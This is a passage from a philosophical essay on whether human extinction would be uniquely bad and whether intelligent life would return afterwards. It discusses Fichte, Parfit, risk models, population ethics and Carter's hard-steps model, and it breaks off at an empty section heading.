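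The claim that no work of reason is ever wholly lost is hardly more convincing. Sophocles wrote more than a hundred plays, but only seven survive complete. Fichte could reply that the missing plays influenced people who influenced others, so something of them remains. This is hard to disprove while there are people the plays could have influenced, but it would plainly be false after human extinction.

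Part of his optimism does not depend on nature calming down, because people can learn to build in ways that reduce the harm disasters do. Dryden recalls Rousseau's reply to Voltaire that the Lisbon earthquake of 1755 would have done less damage if people had built the city differently. Fichte's account of oppression is similar, since people free themselves only after it has become unbearable. But people can learn from a disaster only if some of them survive it, so trial and error cannot protect us from extinction, whether by war or by eruption.

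Fichte is also wrong to infer success from duty. A lifeboat crew may have a duty to row out to a wreck, and perhaps this makes sense only if they have some chance of reaching it, but it doesn't follow that they will get there in time. If duty requires only some chance of success, rather than "certain attainment", Fichte's principle shows at most that humanity isn't bound to fail.

The sentence about death is also not true in the sense Fichte intended. He thinks nature cannot destroy him because nature "exists not if I am not". But if nature existed for billions of years before anyone thought about it, it can carry on without us, and all that follows a death in nature is the birth of other creatures, which is the cycle he called a monster. What remains of his argument is the value judgement that repetition does not make up for losing something meant to last. One can accept it without believing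 that anything guarantees humanity's success.

### Günderrode and Schelling on nature

The claim that nature exists only for reason met resistance in Fichte's own time. The poet Karoline von Günderrode took notes on *The Vocation of Man*, and in 1805 she wrote an essay, "Idea of the Earth", which she could not publish in her lifetime. In the notes she does not share the narrator's horror at being part of nature. She thinks a person becomes aware of being a particular person only by meeting the limits that other beings set, so belonging to a larger whole makes a self possible.

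She had found a weakness in Fichte's argument. He describes nature as full of active powers, such as the one that makes a flower grow into a flower. Yet when he concludes that a product of nature cannot be free, he treats nature as only a chain of outside causes.

Günderrode agreed with Fichte that human beings have a moral task, but she disagreed about its purpose. In his book, people transform the Earth until it suits the ends of reason. In "Idea of the Earth", the Earth has a vocation of its own, and people must transform themselves to help fulfil it. Death is part of this process. Life raises the elements in each person to a higher level, and at death these return to the Earth and go into more developed forms of life.

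Günderrode's idea comes closer to the renewal view than anything in Fichte, because the dead contribute directly to what nature makes next. It is hard to believe now, since the carbon in a body is the same however the person lived. It also doesn't make humans dispensable. Her notes on Fichte suggest she thought the Earth can reach its goal only through human moral activity. If so, early extinction would leave the Earth's development unfinished as well as ours. Many scholars, however, have read her essay as an adaptation of Friedrich Schelling's philosophy of nature, in which moral duties have only a small place.

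Schelling, who had been Fichte's ally, received a copy of *The Vocation of Man* in November 1800. Vater reports that Schelling did not mention it explicitly for nearly a year. He then objected that the book moved the ground of knowledge into faith, which he said had as little place in philosophy as in geometry. In a letter of October 1801 he also complained that nature mattered to Fichte only as a means to human ends. He asked whether Fichte really believed that light exists only so that rational beings can see one another while they talk.

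The question bears on extinction. If light does not exist for our sake, neither do the forces that could kill us, and we have no reason to expect that they won't kill us before our work is done. Schelling derived human consciousness from the basic forces of nature and regarded it as their highest expression. Anyone who expects nature to produce minds again needs a view closer to his than to Fichte's. But the fact that nature has produced minds once does not show that it would do so again.

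### Cosmic Fichteanism

Moynihan draws on Fichte to argue against the renewal view, and calls his position "cosmic Fichteanism". In the terms he borrows from Fichte, a mind runs up against a check (*Anstoß*), which brings a summons to act (*Aufforderung*), and this calls us to a vocation (*Bestimmung*). Moynihan thinks the silence of outer space is the greatest check of all. If the universe is not full of other minds, intelligence could disappear for good. Once we realise this, we should see humanity as a project we are responsible for, and extinction as cutting short a task that nobody else may ever take up.

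He also argues that the loss would be absolute, meaning that we could not measure it by how long minds last or how much of space they occupy. He reasons that values are standards for judging and correcting what we think and do, and a standard does not become invalid because people often fail to meet it. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from our terrible record that humanity should end, but it does not show that the loss would be absolute. The rules of chess also stay valid however often people break them, yet the end of chess would be a modest loss.

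Moynihan's version also departs from Fichte on a central point, because in *The Vocation of Man* the task cannot finally fail. Fichte writes that there is only one possible world, "a thoroughly good world", and that everything in it is to that extent "good, and absolutely legitimate". This closely resembles the faith in a just universe that Moynihan criticises in believers in plenitude. Cosmic Fichteanism keeps the task without guaranteeing its success, which is an improvement because there is little reason to worry about a task that cannot fail.

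Without the Infinite Will, however, Moynihan has to explain where the task comes from. He holds that anyone who thinks has already accepted it, because thinking means being ready to correct one's mistakes. But it follows only that people should correct their mistakes while they are thinking, not that they must ensure somebody goes on thinking after them.

Moynihan also holds that the task is not limited to our species or our biosphere. If so, a successor could take it up, much as Fichte's narrator did not mind who advanced reason. Cosmic Fichteanism is therefore mainly an objection to the renewal view's return premise, on the ground that nothing ensures a successor will come. It gives much less reason to doubt that a successor could replace us.

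### Clinging to safety

Moynihan also accuses people who trust in renewal of being risk-averse, though one would expect him to accuse them of gambling with the future. He borrows the idea from the psychoanalyst Michael Balint, who in *Thrills and Regressions* (1959) distinguished people who cling to what is safe and certain, a tendency he called ocnophilia, from philobats, who are happy to let go and keep moving. In Moynihan's view, believers in plenitude are clinging, because if everything lost comes back, no mistake is final and nobody has to answer for one. He brings the same charge against pessimists like Sade, because people who think nature is entirely evil have also excused themselves from getting anything right.

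A person can be risk-averse in Moynihan's sense and reckless in the ordinary one, because avoiding one risk can increase another. Someone who finds a lump and refuses to see a doctor avoids the risk of bad news but increases the risk of dying. Similarly, a believer in renewal may escape the anxiety of responsibility while increasing the danger of permanent loss. Decision theorists use "risk aversion" to describe people's choices, whereas Moynihan introduces ocnophilia to explain their beliefs.

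Most of this objection to the renewal view is a diagnosis of its believers' motives, and a comforting belief can still be true. A nervous passenger may be right that flying is safe even if she believes it only because she cannot bear to think otherwise. The diagnosis also doesn't fit every believer. Hartmann thought his belief in renewal imposed a terrible duty, not that it gave him an excuse. But the diagnosis fits Fichte rather well. His narrator rejects a purposeless world largely because he finds it intolerable, and he says of his belief that all things prosper in God's world, "I stand fast as a rock".

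Moynihan does have an argument that doesn't depend on psychology. To judge anything, we have to admit that the judgement could be wrong, which requires a difference between how we judge and how we ought to judge. If people think that whatever happens is just, they give up that difference and cannot consistently say that anyone who disagrees with them is mistaken. This argument works against plenitude as a moral doctrine, but not against a biologist who estimates a 30 per cent chance that intelligence would evolve again, because she knows that her estimate could be wrong.

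If people would believe in renewal whether or not it were true, because it comforts them, then its long popularity is no evidence for it. Moynihan has not shown that comfort caused the belief, since his work is a history of ideas, not a study of believers. But the suspicion is reasonable enough that we should ask for independent evidence that intelligent life would return. It is also comforting to believe that humanity matters so much, so we should be equally demanding of people who think its loss would be uniquely bad.

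## Why the permanent loss of a civilisation's future is held to be uniquely bad

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and one that kills everyone. Almost everybody ranks them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit expected most people to say that the larger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone was "very much greater".

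Parfit held that killing the last 1% of humanity would be worse than killing the first 99%. His claim doesn't rest on the number of deaths, since with about 8 billion people alive today, the first 99% is some 7.9 billion deaths and the last 1% only 80 million. His reason is that survivors would have a future. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. He wrote that if this whole possible history lasted a day, less than a second would have passed so far.

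Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness minus suffering, would count all the happiness that later generations would have had. Parfit cites Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, who thought that destroying mankind would be the greatest conceivable crime. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about science, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would agree because the highest achievements of these kinds probably lie ahead. Parfit's example was ethics without religion, which he said many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

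Nothing that either group values is unique to humans. Another species could be happy and do science, so Parfit's comparison alone does not refute the renewal view.

### The argument from size

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that the potential lost would be at least 10<sup>16</sup> human lives of normal length. The figure assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, and that each lives for a century. It is more than a million times the number of people alive today. Rendall quotes an estimate of the same order, on which Parfit's total war would be "something like a million times worse" than the war with survivors.

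Other estimates are far lower. Rendall also reports that in 2004 Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion, which he called very conservative. That is less than $100,000 for each of the 6.4 billion people alive at the time, even if we assign no value to anyone born later. Whether extinction is uniquely bad or just terrible depends mostly on how much weight we give to future people.

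Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on threats to humanity's survival, has written that all of history so far may come to seem a mere prelude. Mogensen points out that Ord is describing what humanity could achieve, and that Ord says he is not making a prophecy. Parfit was just as careful in the last book he published in his lifetime, saying only that our descendants might make the future very good.

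This caution matters because a larger future multiplies the bad as well as the good. If the average life were slightly worse than no life at all, 10<sup>16</sup> such lives would be a disaster, and extinction would prevent it. Todd May, one of the pessimists Mogensen cites, thinks we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable, because people torment so many animals and are likely to continue. Anyone who argues from size has to answer May first, by showing that the good in the future would probably outweigh the bad.

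### How people judge Parfit's cases

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's guess about what most people think by asking 1,251 British participants to rank three outcomes. In the basic version, these were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. The researchers chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. About five in six participants gave the expected ranking. These participants then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%.

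The other participants saw one of four altered versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras. In another, it left people alive but unable to have children. A third kept the original catastrophe and added a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless everyone died. The fourth, utopian version described a very long future without war, crime or depression, which humanity would enjoy whether there was no catastrophe or one that killed 80% of people. The team then repeated all five versions with 855 Americans, and the basic and utopian versions with 196 Oxford students. The table covers only participants who gave the expected ranking, and shows the percentage who thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater one.

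| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| People die, with a reminder about the future | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| People die, and any survivors have a utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was right that most people disagree with him. Schubert and colleagues explain this partly by people's sympathy for the victims, which draws attention to the immediate deaths, and partly by people's failure to think about the long run unless prompted. The first explanation would account for the higher figures for zebras and for sterility, although among Americans the effect of sterility was too small to rule out chance.

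The description of utopia had the largest effect, and the researchers conclude that people care how good the lost future would have been. This is probably true, but the utopian version also guaranteed that humanity would recover after 80% die, whereas the reminder presented recovery only as possible. That guarantee may account for some of the difference between 50% and 77%.

In a separate sample of people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking sided with Parfit in the basic version. The researchers also found that participants who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to agree with him. They suggest that careful thought may lead people to Parfit's view, though this correlation is weak evidence for that.

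A later survey, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), did not repeat Parfit's comparison. It found that between 66% and 70% of its American and Chinese samples thought extinction within a century would be bad, and fewer than 10% thought it would be good. The reasons people endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. When Americans ranked eight problems for society to tackle, the risk of extinction came sixth, just below law and order. In another American sample, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and said it would have to be 30% to become the top priority. People who thought extinction a million times worse than any other disaster would be unlikely to set such a high threshold.

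Surveys weaken the objection that Parfit's view conflicts with common sense, though they can't settle whether he is right. Half of the British participants who gave the expected ranking shared his view after a short reminder that there would be a future to lose.

### Nobody left to try again

Another argument, which the American journalist Jonathan Schell made in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), a book about nuclear war, depends less on how large the future is. After any lesser disaster, somebody remains to rebuild and take more care next time, but nobody remains after extinction. Schell concluded that once we know a nuclear war might end the species, we have no right to gamble on it, because nobody would get another chance. Ord likewise rules out trial and error with such risks in *The Precipice* (2020).

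Many ordinary losses are irreversible too. When the university library at Louvain burned in 1914, many of its manuscripts were permanently lost. But people rebuilt the library, other scholars wrote new books, and readers came back. Human extinction would leave no one to make up for what was lost.

Permanence is not always bad, however. Eradicating smallpox would be less of an achievement if the disease were likely to return. Someone who expects the human future to be mostly miserable can likewise see the permanence of extinction as a good thing. Schell's argument therefore seems to need the same optimism as the argument from size, but economists have shown that a weaker assumption may be enough.

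### Keeping the choice open

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it when nobody yet knows how valuable the area will turn out to be. Development is permanent, but people who preserve the area now can still develop it later. If they will know more by then, waiting has a value that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value, though economists usually call it option value. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

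Suppose humanity's future is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and ending humanity now is worth 0. If people must either end humanity now or carry on whatever happens, they have no reason to prefer one to the other, because ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. But if they can wait, learn which future they are in, and end humanity only if that future is bad, waiting is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, which extinction now would lose.

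The preference for waiting in this example arises only because extinction is irreversible, whereas people who survive can still choose it later. Nobody in the example is risk-averse in any sense.

The argument still holds if we expect a successor to humanity. Suppose the chance of a successor makes extinction worth 4 instead of 0. Ending humanity now is then worth 4, but waiting is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7, provided a successor would be just as likely if humanity ended later. Extinction now would be better than waiting only if it were worth more than 10, the value of our own future if it goes well.

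All this depends on people in a bad future being able and willing to end it. If there is only a one in five chance that they would, the value of waiting in the original example drops from 5 to 1. If the future also has, say, a 60% chance of being bad and a 40% chance of being good, waiting is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.8 × (−10) = −0.8, and ending things now is slightly better.

There are good reasons to doubt that people would end a bad future. Those in charge might be enjoying themselves while others suffered, and the victims might be as powerless as farm animals are today. The cruelty and indifference that made the future bad would also make its rulers unlikely to end it. Even decent people might be unwilling to make that decision, or might learn the truth only after a great deal of suffering.

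This objection is strong when the worst futures are also the most likely, but it leaves out reform, which would be better than extinction. People able and willing to end a bad future could usually improve it instead. If they could turn the −10 into +5, waiting would be worth 7.5. The prospect of reform is a more plausible reason to keep the choice open than that of a well-timed extinction.

Extinction is not the only way to lose option value, though. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also close off the choice, and people would have to live under it.

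### If the danger never passes

Parfit assumed that if humanity avoids destroying itself, it may well last for a large part of the next billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows how much depends on this assumption. In his simplest model, which he takes from Ord, every century of human existence has the same value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction *r*. Humanity gets through the coming century with probability 1 − *r*, through the next one as well with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

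*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The whole future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%. Parfit's billion years would be ten million centuries.

We can use the model to check Parfit's comparison. Suppose the war that kills 99% makes the next three centuries worthless, after which life returns to normal. If the extinction risk is 20% per century, this war destroys (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512)*v*, or about 1.95*v*, of expected value, and killing everyone destroys a further 2.05*v*. The two losses are almost equal because humanity would probably not have lasted long anyway. If the risk is only 0.1%, the losses are about 3*v* and 996*v*, so the second is far larger, as Parfit claimed.

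Thorstad is mainly interested in what we gain by reducing the risk. Suppose some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks as they were. It raises our chance of surviving the century by *fr*. Surviving the century is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of the century itself plus the expected value of everything after it. The gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. Even removing this century's risk completely is therefore worth no more than one extra century. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut raises our chance of survival by more, but the value of surviving is lower by the same factor.

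This is awkward for people who say both that the risk is very high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad tries several changes to the model. In one, each century is better than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, then gains half a century's value. In another, an action makes the same cut in every century for ever, which gains five-ninths of a century's value.

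A better reply for the pessimist is what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will soon fall very low. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth only about three. In Thorstad's analogy, someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend should put great effort into surviving it, but someone who faces that chance every day for a year will almost certainly die whatever happens and might do better to enjoy the time left.

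Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Some pessimists hope that humanity will take more care of its future as it grows wiser, for instance by becoming more united. But two countries already contain more than 15% of the world's people each. Uniting the world would multiply the number of people either government is responsible for by less than seven, while the risk would have to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that the worst dangers come more from new technology than from consumption, and that societies rarely spend on safety as sensibly as Aschenbrenner's model requires.

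Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude in *The Paradox of Doom* that the risk of extinction makes people more impatient and gives them less reason to invest in preventing it. People can partly make up for the prospect of their own deaths by having children, but this does not help against a danger that would kill the children too. This impatience may help explain why societies neglect the danger, but it doesn't show that they are right to do so.

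*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, questions how high the risk is. The economist Nicholas Stern used a figure of 0.1% a year, or about 10% a century, which Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. Surviving this century is worth about 10*v* on Stern's figure and about 100*v* on one ten times lower. Someone who finds the two equally credible should value survival at about 55*v*, as if the risk were just under 2% a century, which is much closer to the lower figure than to Stern's. A lower estimate of the risk raises the value of removing a fixed amount of it, such as the risk from one particular weapon, but not the value of cutting the whole risk by a fraction *f*, which is *fv* at any level of risk.

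The same reply quotes Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of lasting a billion years. This is a more serious problem for the simple model, because even a constant risk of 0.1% per century makes it practically impossible to survive ten million centuries. Anyone who thinks there is a 1% chance of surviving that long values the future at 100,000 centuries at least. Thorstad has shown that pessimists need some reason to expect the danger to pass. But reducing Parfit's billion years to a handful of centuries would require great confidence that the danger will never pass.

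### If the population never recovers

Parfit's comparison also assumes that the surviving 1% would eventually repopulate the Earth. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, checked this assumption against three models of how people decide how many children to have, and only one clearly supported it.

In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a catastrophe the survivors have more land each, become richer and have more children until the population returns to its old level. In a second model, social norms determine family size, so if half of the population dies, the population stays half as large as it would otherwise have been. The third, the Barro–Becker model, is the standard economic account of modern fertility. When workers are scarce, wages rise, which makes children more affordable but also makes taking time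 off work to raise them more expensive. In Alexandrie and Eden's calculations, the second effect is larger after any catastrophe that kills over about 13% of people, and the population ends up even further below its previous path. They warn against relying on the exact numbers.

Another of their results concerns a nuclear war that kills half of the world's people and destroys half of its capital, such as factories and buildings. Each survivor has as much capital to work with as before, so wages don't change. In standard economic models, each person then chooses to have as many children as before, so the population stays at half of what it would have been for as long as the model holds.

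Applying this result to Parfit's case would reverse his conclusion. If a war killed 99% of people and destroyed 99% of capital, the population would stay at 1% of what it would otherwise have been. The war would then prevent 99% of all future lives, and killing the survivors too would prevent only the remaining 1%.

Alexandrie and Eden draw a more modest conclusion about where to spend money. They assume that governments already divide their safety spending so that the last dollar spent on each danger saves the same number of present lives. For someone who cares about all generations equally, a danger's priority then depends on the percentage of lives lost to it in the long run, divided by the percentage lost now. This ratio is 100/100 for extinction and 50/50 for the war that destroys half of everything, so preventing one is as cost-effective as preventing the other.

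They also estimate that saving one life with bed nets costs about $5,000, and that providing an average person's share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. If the resulting increase in population were permanent, this spending would be about a thousand times as effective as preventing pandemics, based on a published estimate for the latter. They don't ask anyone to believe this figure, which depends on the Barro–Becker model holding indefinitely.

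*Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a forum post about their work, points out that money rarely protects us against catastrophes of only one size. Preparing for pandemics makes mild, severe and extinction-level outbreaks all less likely, so we can't compare separate budgets for each. This makes it harder to show that preventing extinction is the best use of money, and equally hard to show that something else is better.

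It is hard to believe that the population would never recover over Parfit's timescale. There were a few million people ten thousand years ago, and there are 8 billion now. Alexandrie and Eden note that economists generally consider the Malthusian model irrelevant to modern fertility and that birth rates in many countries are below replacement. But they add that natural selection might eventually favour people who want large families, and resources would then limit the population again. A billion years is ample time for that, and for norms about family size to change many times.

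Parfit's other group, who care about science, art and justice, would consider extinction uniquely bad even if the alternative were a permanently small population. Eighty million people, slightly fewer than live in Germany, could still write symphonies and prove theorems, and could decide to have more children.

### People who never exist

Some people would reject Parfit's view even if the future were certain to be long and happy. They point out that a couple who decide not to have a child wrong nobody, however happy the child would have been, because there is no child to complain. Yet it would be wrong to have a child whose life would be nothing but agony. Philosophers call this pair of judgements the procreation asymmetry. In 1973 Jan Narveson defended a similar view, that we should favour making people happy but be neutral about making happy people. If he is right, the 10<sup>16</sup> people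 in Bostrom's estimate lose nothing by never existing, and the main difference between Parfit's two wars is the deaths of the last 1%.

Parfit argued that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody. A policy of using up the Earth's resources would gradually change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries different people would exist. The people living in the depleted world would not have existed without the policy, so if their lives are worth living, it has not made them worse off. Most of us still think it was a bad policy. This is a strong reply to the claim that an act which wrongs nobody can't be bad, but it doesn't show that adding more happy people makes an outcome better. Parfit admitted that he had not found a satisfactory theory of that. Simply adding up happiness leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population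 with lives barely worth living would be better than billions of people with excellent lives.

The asymmetry can also seem to make extinction desirable. Any long future will contain some people whose lives are worse than nothing. If their misery counts against the future and everyone else's happiness doesn't count in its favour, it would be better to have no future. Mogensen rejects this inference in the working paper *Do not go gentle*, arguing that it rests on a misunderstanding of the sense in which adding happy people is neutral.

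The philosopher John Broome has shown why "neutral" cannot mean "exactly as good". If adding Ann to the world left it exactly as good whether she was happy or even happier, the two worlds that contain her would be equally good, but the one in which she is happier is clearly better. A defender of the asymmetry should therefore say that a world with Ann and a world without her cannot be ranked precisely, so that neither is better and they are not equal either. With this kind of neutrality, adding something bad may leave the ranking unchanged. If a future with a billion happy people is neither better nor worse than an empty one, adding one miserable person need not make it worse than the empty one.

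This answers the argument for extinction without giving a reason to oppose it, because if the two futures can't be ranked, the empty one is not worse. A more moderate view gives possible people some weight, but less than people who exist anyway, and in Parfit's case a little weight is enough. At a thousandth of the usual weight, 10<sup>16</sup> future people still count as much as 10<sup>13</sup> present ones, over a thousand times the current population. Anyone who gives possible people no weight needs some other reason to regret extinction, such as the achievements it would prevent, the unfinished projects of the last generations or a value that humanity has for its own sake.

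## Whether intelligent life would return after human extinction

Parfit's comparison leaves out the possibility that other intelligent life would take humanity's place after a war that killed everyone. The return premise is that it would, either because another intelligent species would evolve on Earth or because civilisations exist on other planets. The fossil record gives us some evidence about Earth, but we have very little about other planets because nobody has yet found life on any of them.

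### What would be left to start from

The chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth depends on how humans die out. A disease that killed only humans would leave chimpanzees, whose ancestors separated from ours several million years ago, along with elephants, crows and other intelligent animals. A disaster that killed every land vertebrate heavier than about 25 kg would leave far fewer intelligent animals. An asteroid caused a similar extinction 66 million years ago, and it took all the time since then for humans to evolve from the small mammals that survived.

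Chimpanzees have had as much time as humans since the two lines separated, and they have built nothing like a civilisation. The fact that our ancestors needed no more than a few million years therefore does not mean that chimpanzees would take over that quickly after our extinction. It also does not show that the change was easy. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* raises the possibility that a difficult step happens quickly when it competes with an easier one that leads to a dead end. Most lineages would then take the easy route and get stuck, and the few that succeeded would be those that happened to take the difficult step early.

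Evolution sometimes repeats itself. A Big Think article based on an interview with Ord gives the example of the Aldabra rail, a flightless bird on an atoll in the Indian Ocean. Rails flew there from Madagascar, and without predators their descendants lost the ability to fly, so they died out when the sea covered the atoll. More rails later flew over from Madagascar, and their descendants also became flightless. This could happen only because the parent species had survived on Madagascar, as the seeds of Kant's flowers survive a frost, but our own parent species is long extinct.

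Even with the rails, a trait returned rather than a species. According to the same article, the odds of evolution reassembling an extinct species' whole genome are effectively zero. Diderot's two-legged animal will therefore not return, though something with human-like intelligence might.

### The time left

Another intelligent species would have to evolve on Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. The sun is slowly getting brighter, and as the Earth warms, rain reacts faster with rock and removes more carbon dioxide from the air. Plants need carbon dioxide, so they could starve before they overheat. In 1982 James Lovelock and Michael Whitfield estimated that plants had only another 100 million years. Most later estimates are about a billion years.

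Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, raised the figure to between 1.6 and 1.86 billion years. They argue that these reactions depend less on temperature than earlier studies assumed. If so, enough carbon dioxide stays in the air for plants to survive until heat kills them. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) tested this result under a wide range of assumptions about similar reactions on the sea floor and found that 1.86 billion years was still plausible and more than a billion very likely. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a more detailed climate model and got between 1.35 and 1.87 billion years.

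These figures are for plants, and the highest are for exceptionally tough ones. Graham and his co-authors set their limit at 65°C because one grass can survive long daily exposure to soil that hot if its roots host a fungus infected with a particular virus. Large animals would die out long before temperatures reached that limit. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's simulations with today's level of carbon dioxide, the Earth's average temperature rises from 15°C now to 28°C in a billion years and 36°C, close to human body temperature, in a billion and a half. If falling carbon dioxide keeps the planet cool instead, most of today's plant species will have too little of the gas in about half a billion years, by the conventional limit for carbon dioxide.

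According to *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), intelligent life has at most another 0.9 billion years, and mammals and birds would be the first animals to die out because they need the most oxygen. Ord told Big Think that complex life probably has only about 500 million years left. It seems reasonable to estimate that a successor anything like us would have between 500 million and a billion years to evolve.

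### The hard-steps model

Half a billion years is more than seven times as long as it took to get from the end of the dinosaurs to humans. It would still not be enough time for intelligent life to return if intelligence depends on events so improbable that they usually take far longer, as the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983.

Carter noted that intelligent life took over 4 billion years to appear on Earth, which is similar to the sun's lifetime of about 10 billion years, though the two periods have no obvious connection. If evolution usually produced intelligence much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. It would be a remarkable accident if it usually took about as long as a star lasts. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than any star lasts. Most planets would then never produce intelligence, and the few that do would tend to produce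 it late, as Earth did.

He explained the delay by a small number of hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he defines a hard step as one that is against the odds in the time allowed. Suppose that each step takes *β* years on average, and that *t* years are left, where *t* is much smaller than *β*. The chance that one step happens in time is about *t*/*β*. If *k* steps have to happen in order, the chance is about

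(*t*/*β*)<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!

where *k*! = *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1 is the number of orders in which the steps could occur, only one of which is right. Halving the time halves the chance if there is one step to repeat, and cuts it to an eighth if there are three.

The chance that intelligent life returns therefore depends heavily on how many steps have to happen again. Suppose *β* is 5 billion years, about as long as the Earth will have been habitable in total, so that each step is only just hard. One step then has about an 18% chance of happening in the next billion years and just under a 10% chance in the next half billion. The chances that three steps all happen in those periods are about 1 in 870 and 1 in 6,500. If the steps were much harder, all four chances would be much lower.

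The cause of extinction affects both the time available for evolution (*t*) and the number of hard steps it must repeat (*k*). A disaster that set evolution back by 66 million years would use up 13% of the next 500 million years. If evolution had one hard step to repeat, this would lower the chance of a successor by about 13%, and if it had three, by about 35%. The chance would fall much further if the disaster also undid a hard step that evolution had already taken.

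Carter's model can also be used to estimate how many hard steps there have been. If there were *n*, the last tends to come after a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the habitable period, so *n* is roughly the time elapsed divided by the time left. If the Earth has been habitable for 4.4 billion years and has one billion to go, *n* is between four and five. Graham and colleagues point out that with 1.86 billion years to go, it is only about 2.4. A longer future for the Earth strengthens the return premise both by allowing more time and by suggesting that fewer steps were hard. But the estimate is very rough, and they add that a single hard step could be improbable enough to make intelligent life extremely rare.

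In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) used dates from the fossil record to estimate how improbable the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence were. They first assumed that the average wait for each transition could be anything from a few minutes to ten billion billion years, with every order of magnitude equally likely. In their model with three transitions, this assumption gave a 27% probability that an Earth-like planet has a better than 1% chance of producing intelligence in time. Once they took the dates into account, that probability fell below 1%.

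Much of this result comes from the starting assumption, because waits of ten billion billion years are hard to rule out once one has allowed for them. But the assumption would have to change a lot to reverse the conclusion. To reach even a 10% probability that the chance of intelligence is above 10%, one would have to assume that no transition takes more than about 40 billion years on average. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this unrealistically strict. For example, they suggest that language might have required a particular combination of genes, none of them useful without the others.

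Their result also covers every step from a lifeless planet to language, most of which would not have to happen again on Earth. Complex cells, sexual reproduction and large-brained animals would all survive a virus that killed only humans. Unless the evolution of human intelligence itself involved several hard steps, *k* would be at most 1.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Intelligence could be very improbable even though it appeared on the only inhabited planet we know of, because nobody can ask how probable it is on a planet where it never appeared. Similarly, if a survey asked lottery winners whether they had ever won, they would all say yes, whether one ticket in ten wins or one in ten million. We should expect to find that we exist however rare intelligence is.

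The same applies to everything that had to happen before we could exist, such as the origin of life. In the model Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use, the dates we observe remain possible however long the average wait becomes. The dates are strong evidence against very short waits but hardly any evidence against very long ones.

Some philosophers think we can infer more than this from our existence. According to the self-indication assumption, each of us should favour theories on which there are more observers. If there are either ten civilisations like ours or ten billion, and both possibilities were equally likely at the outset, we should be a billion times more confident of the larger number. This would reverse the conclusion of Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors and strongly support the return premise. But by the same reasoning, we could be almost certain that the universe is enormous or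 infinite without ever looking through a telescope. They consider this a good reason to be suspicious of the assumption.

Evolutionary steps that happened more than once are better evidence than our own existence, which required each step to happen only once. Multicellular life seems to have evolved over 40 times, so it cannot be astronomically improbable. A second, independent case of human-like intelligence would show the same about the last step, but we know of none.

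### The case against hard steps

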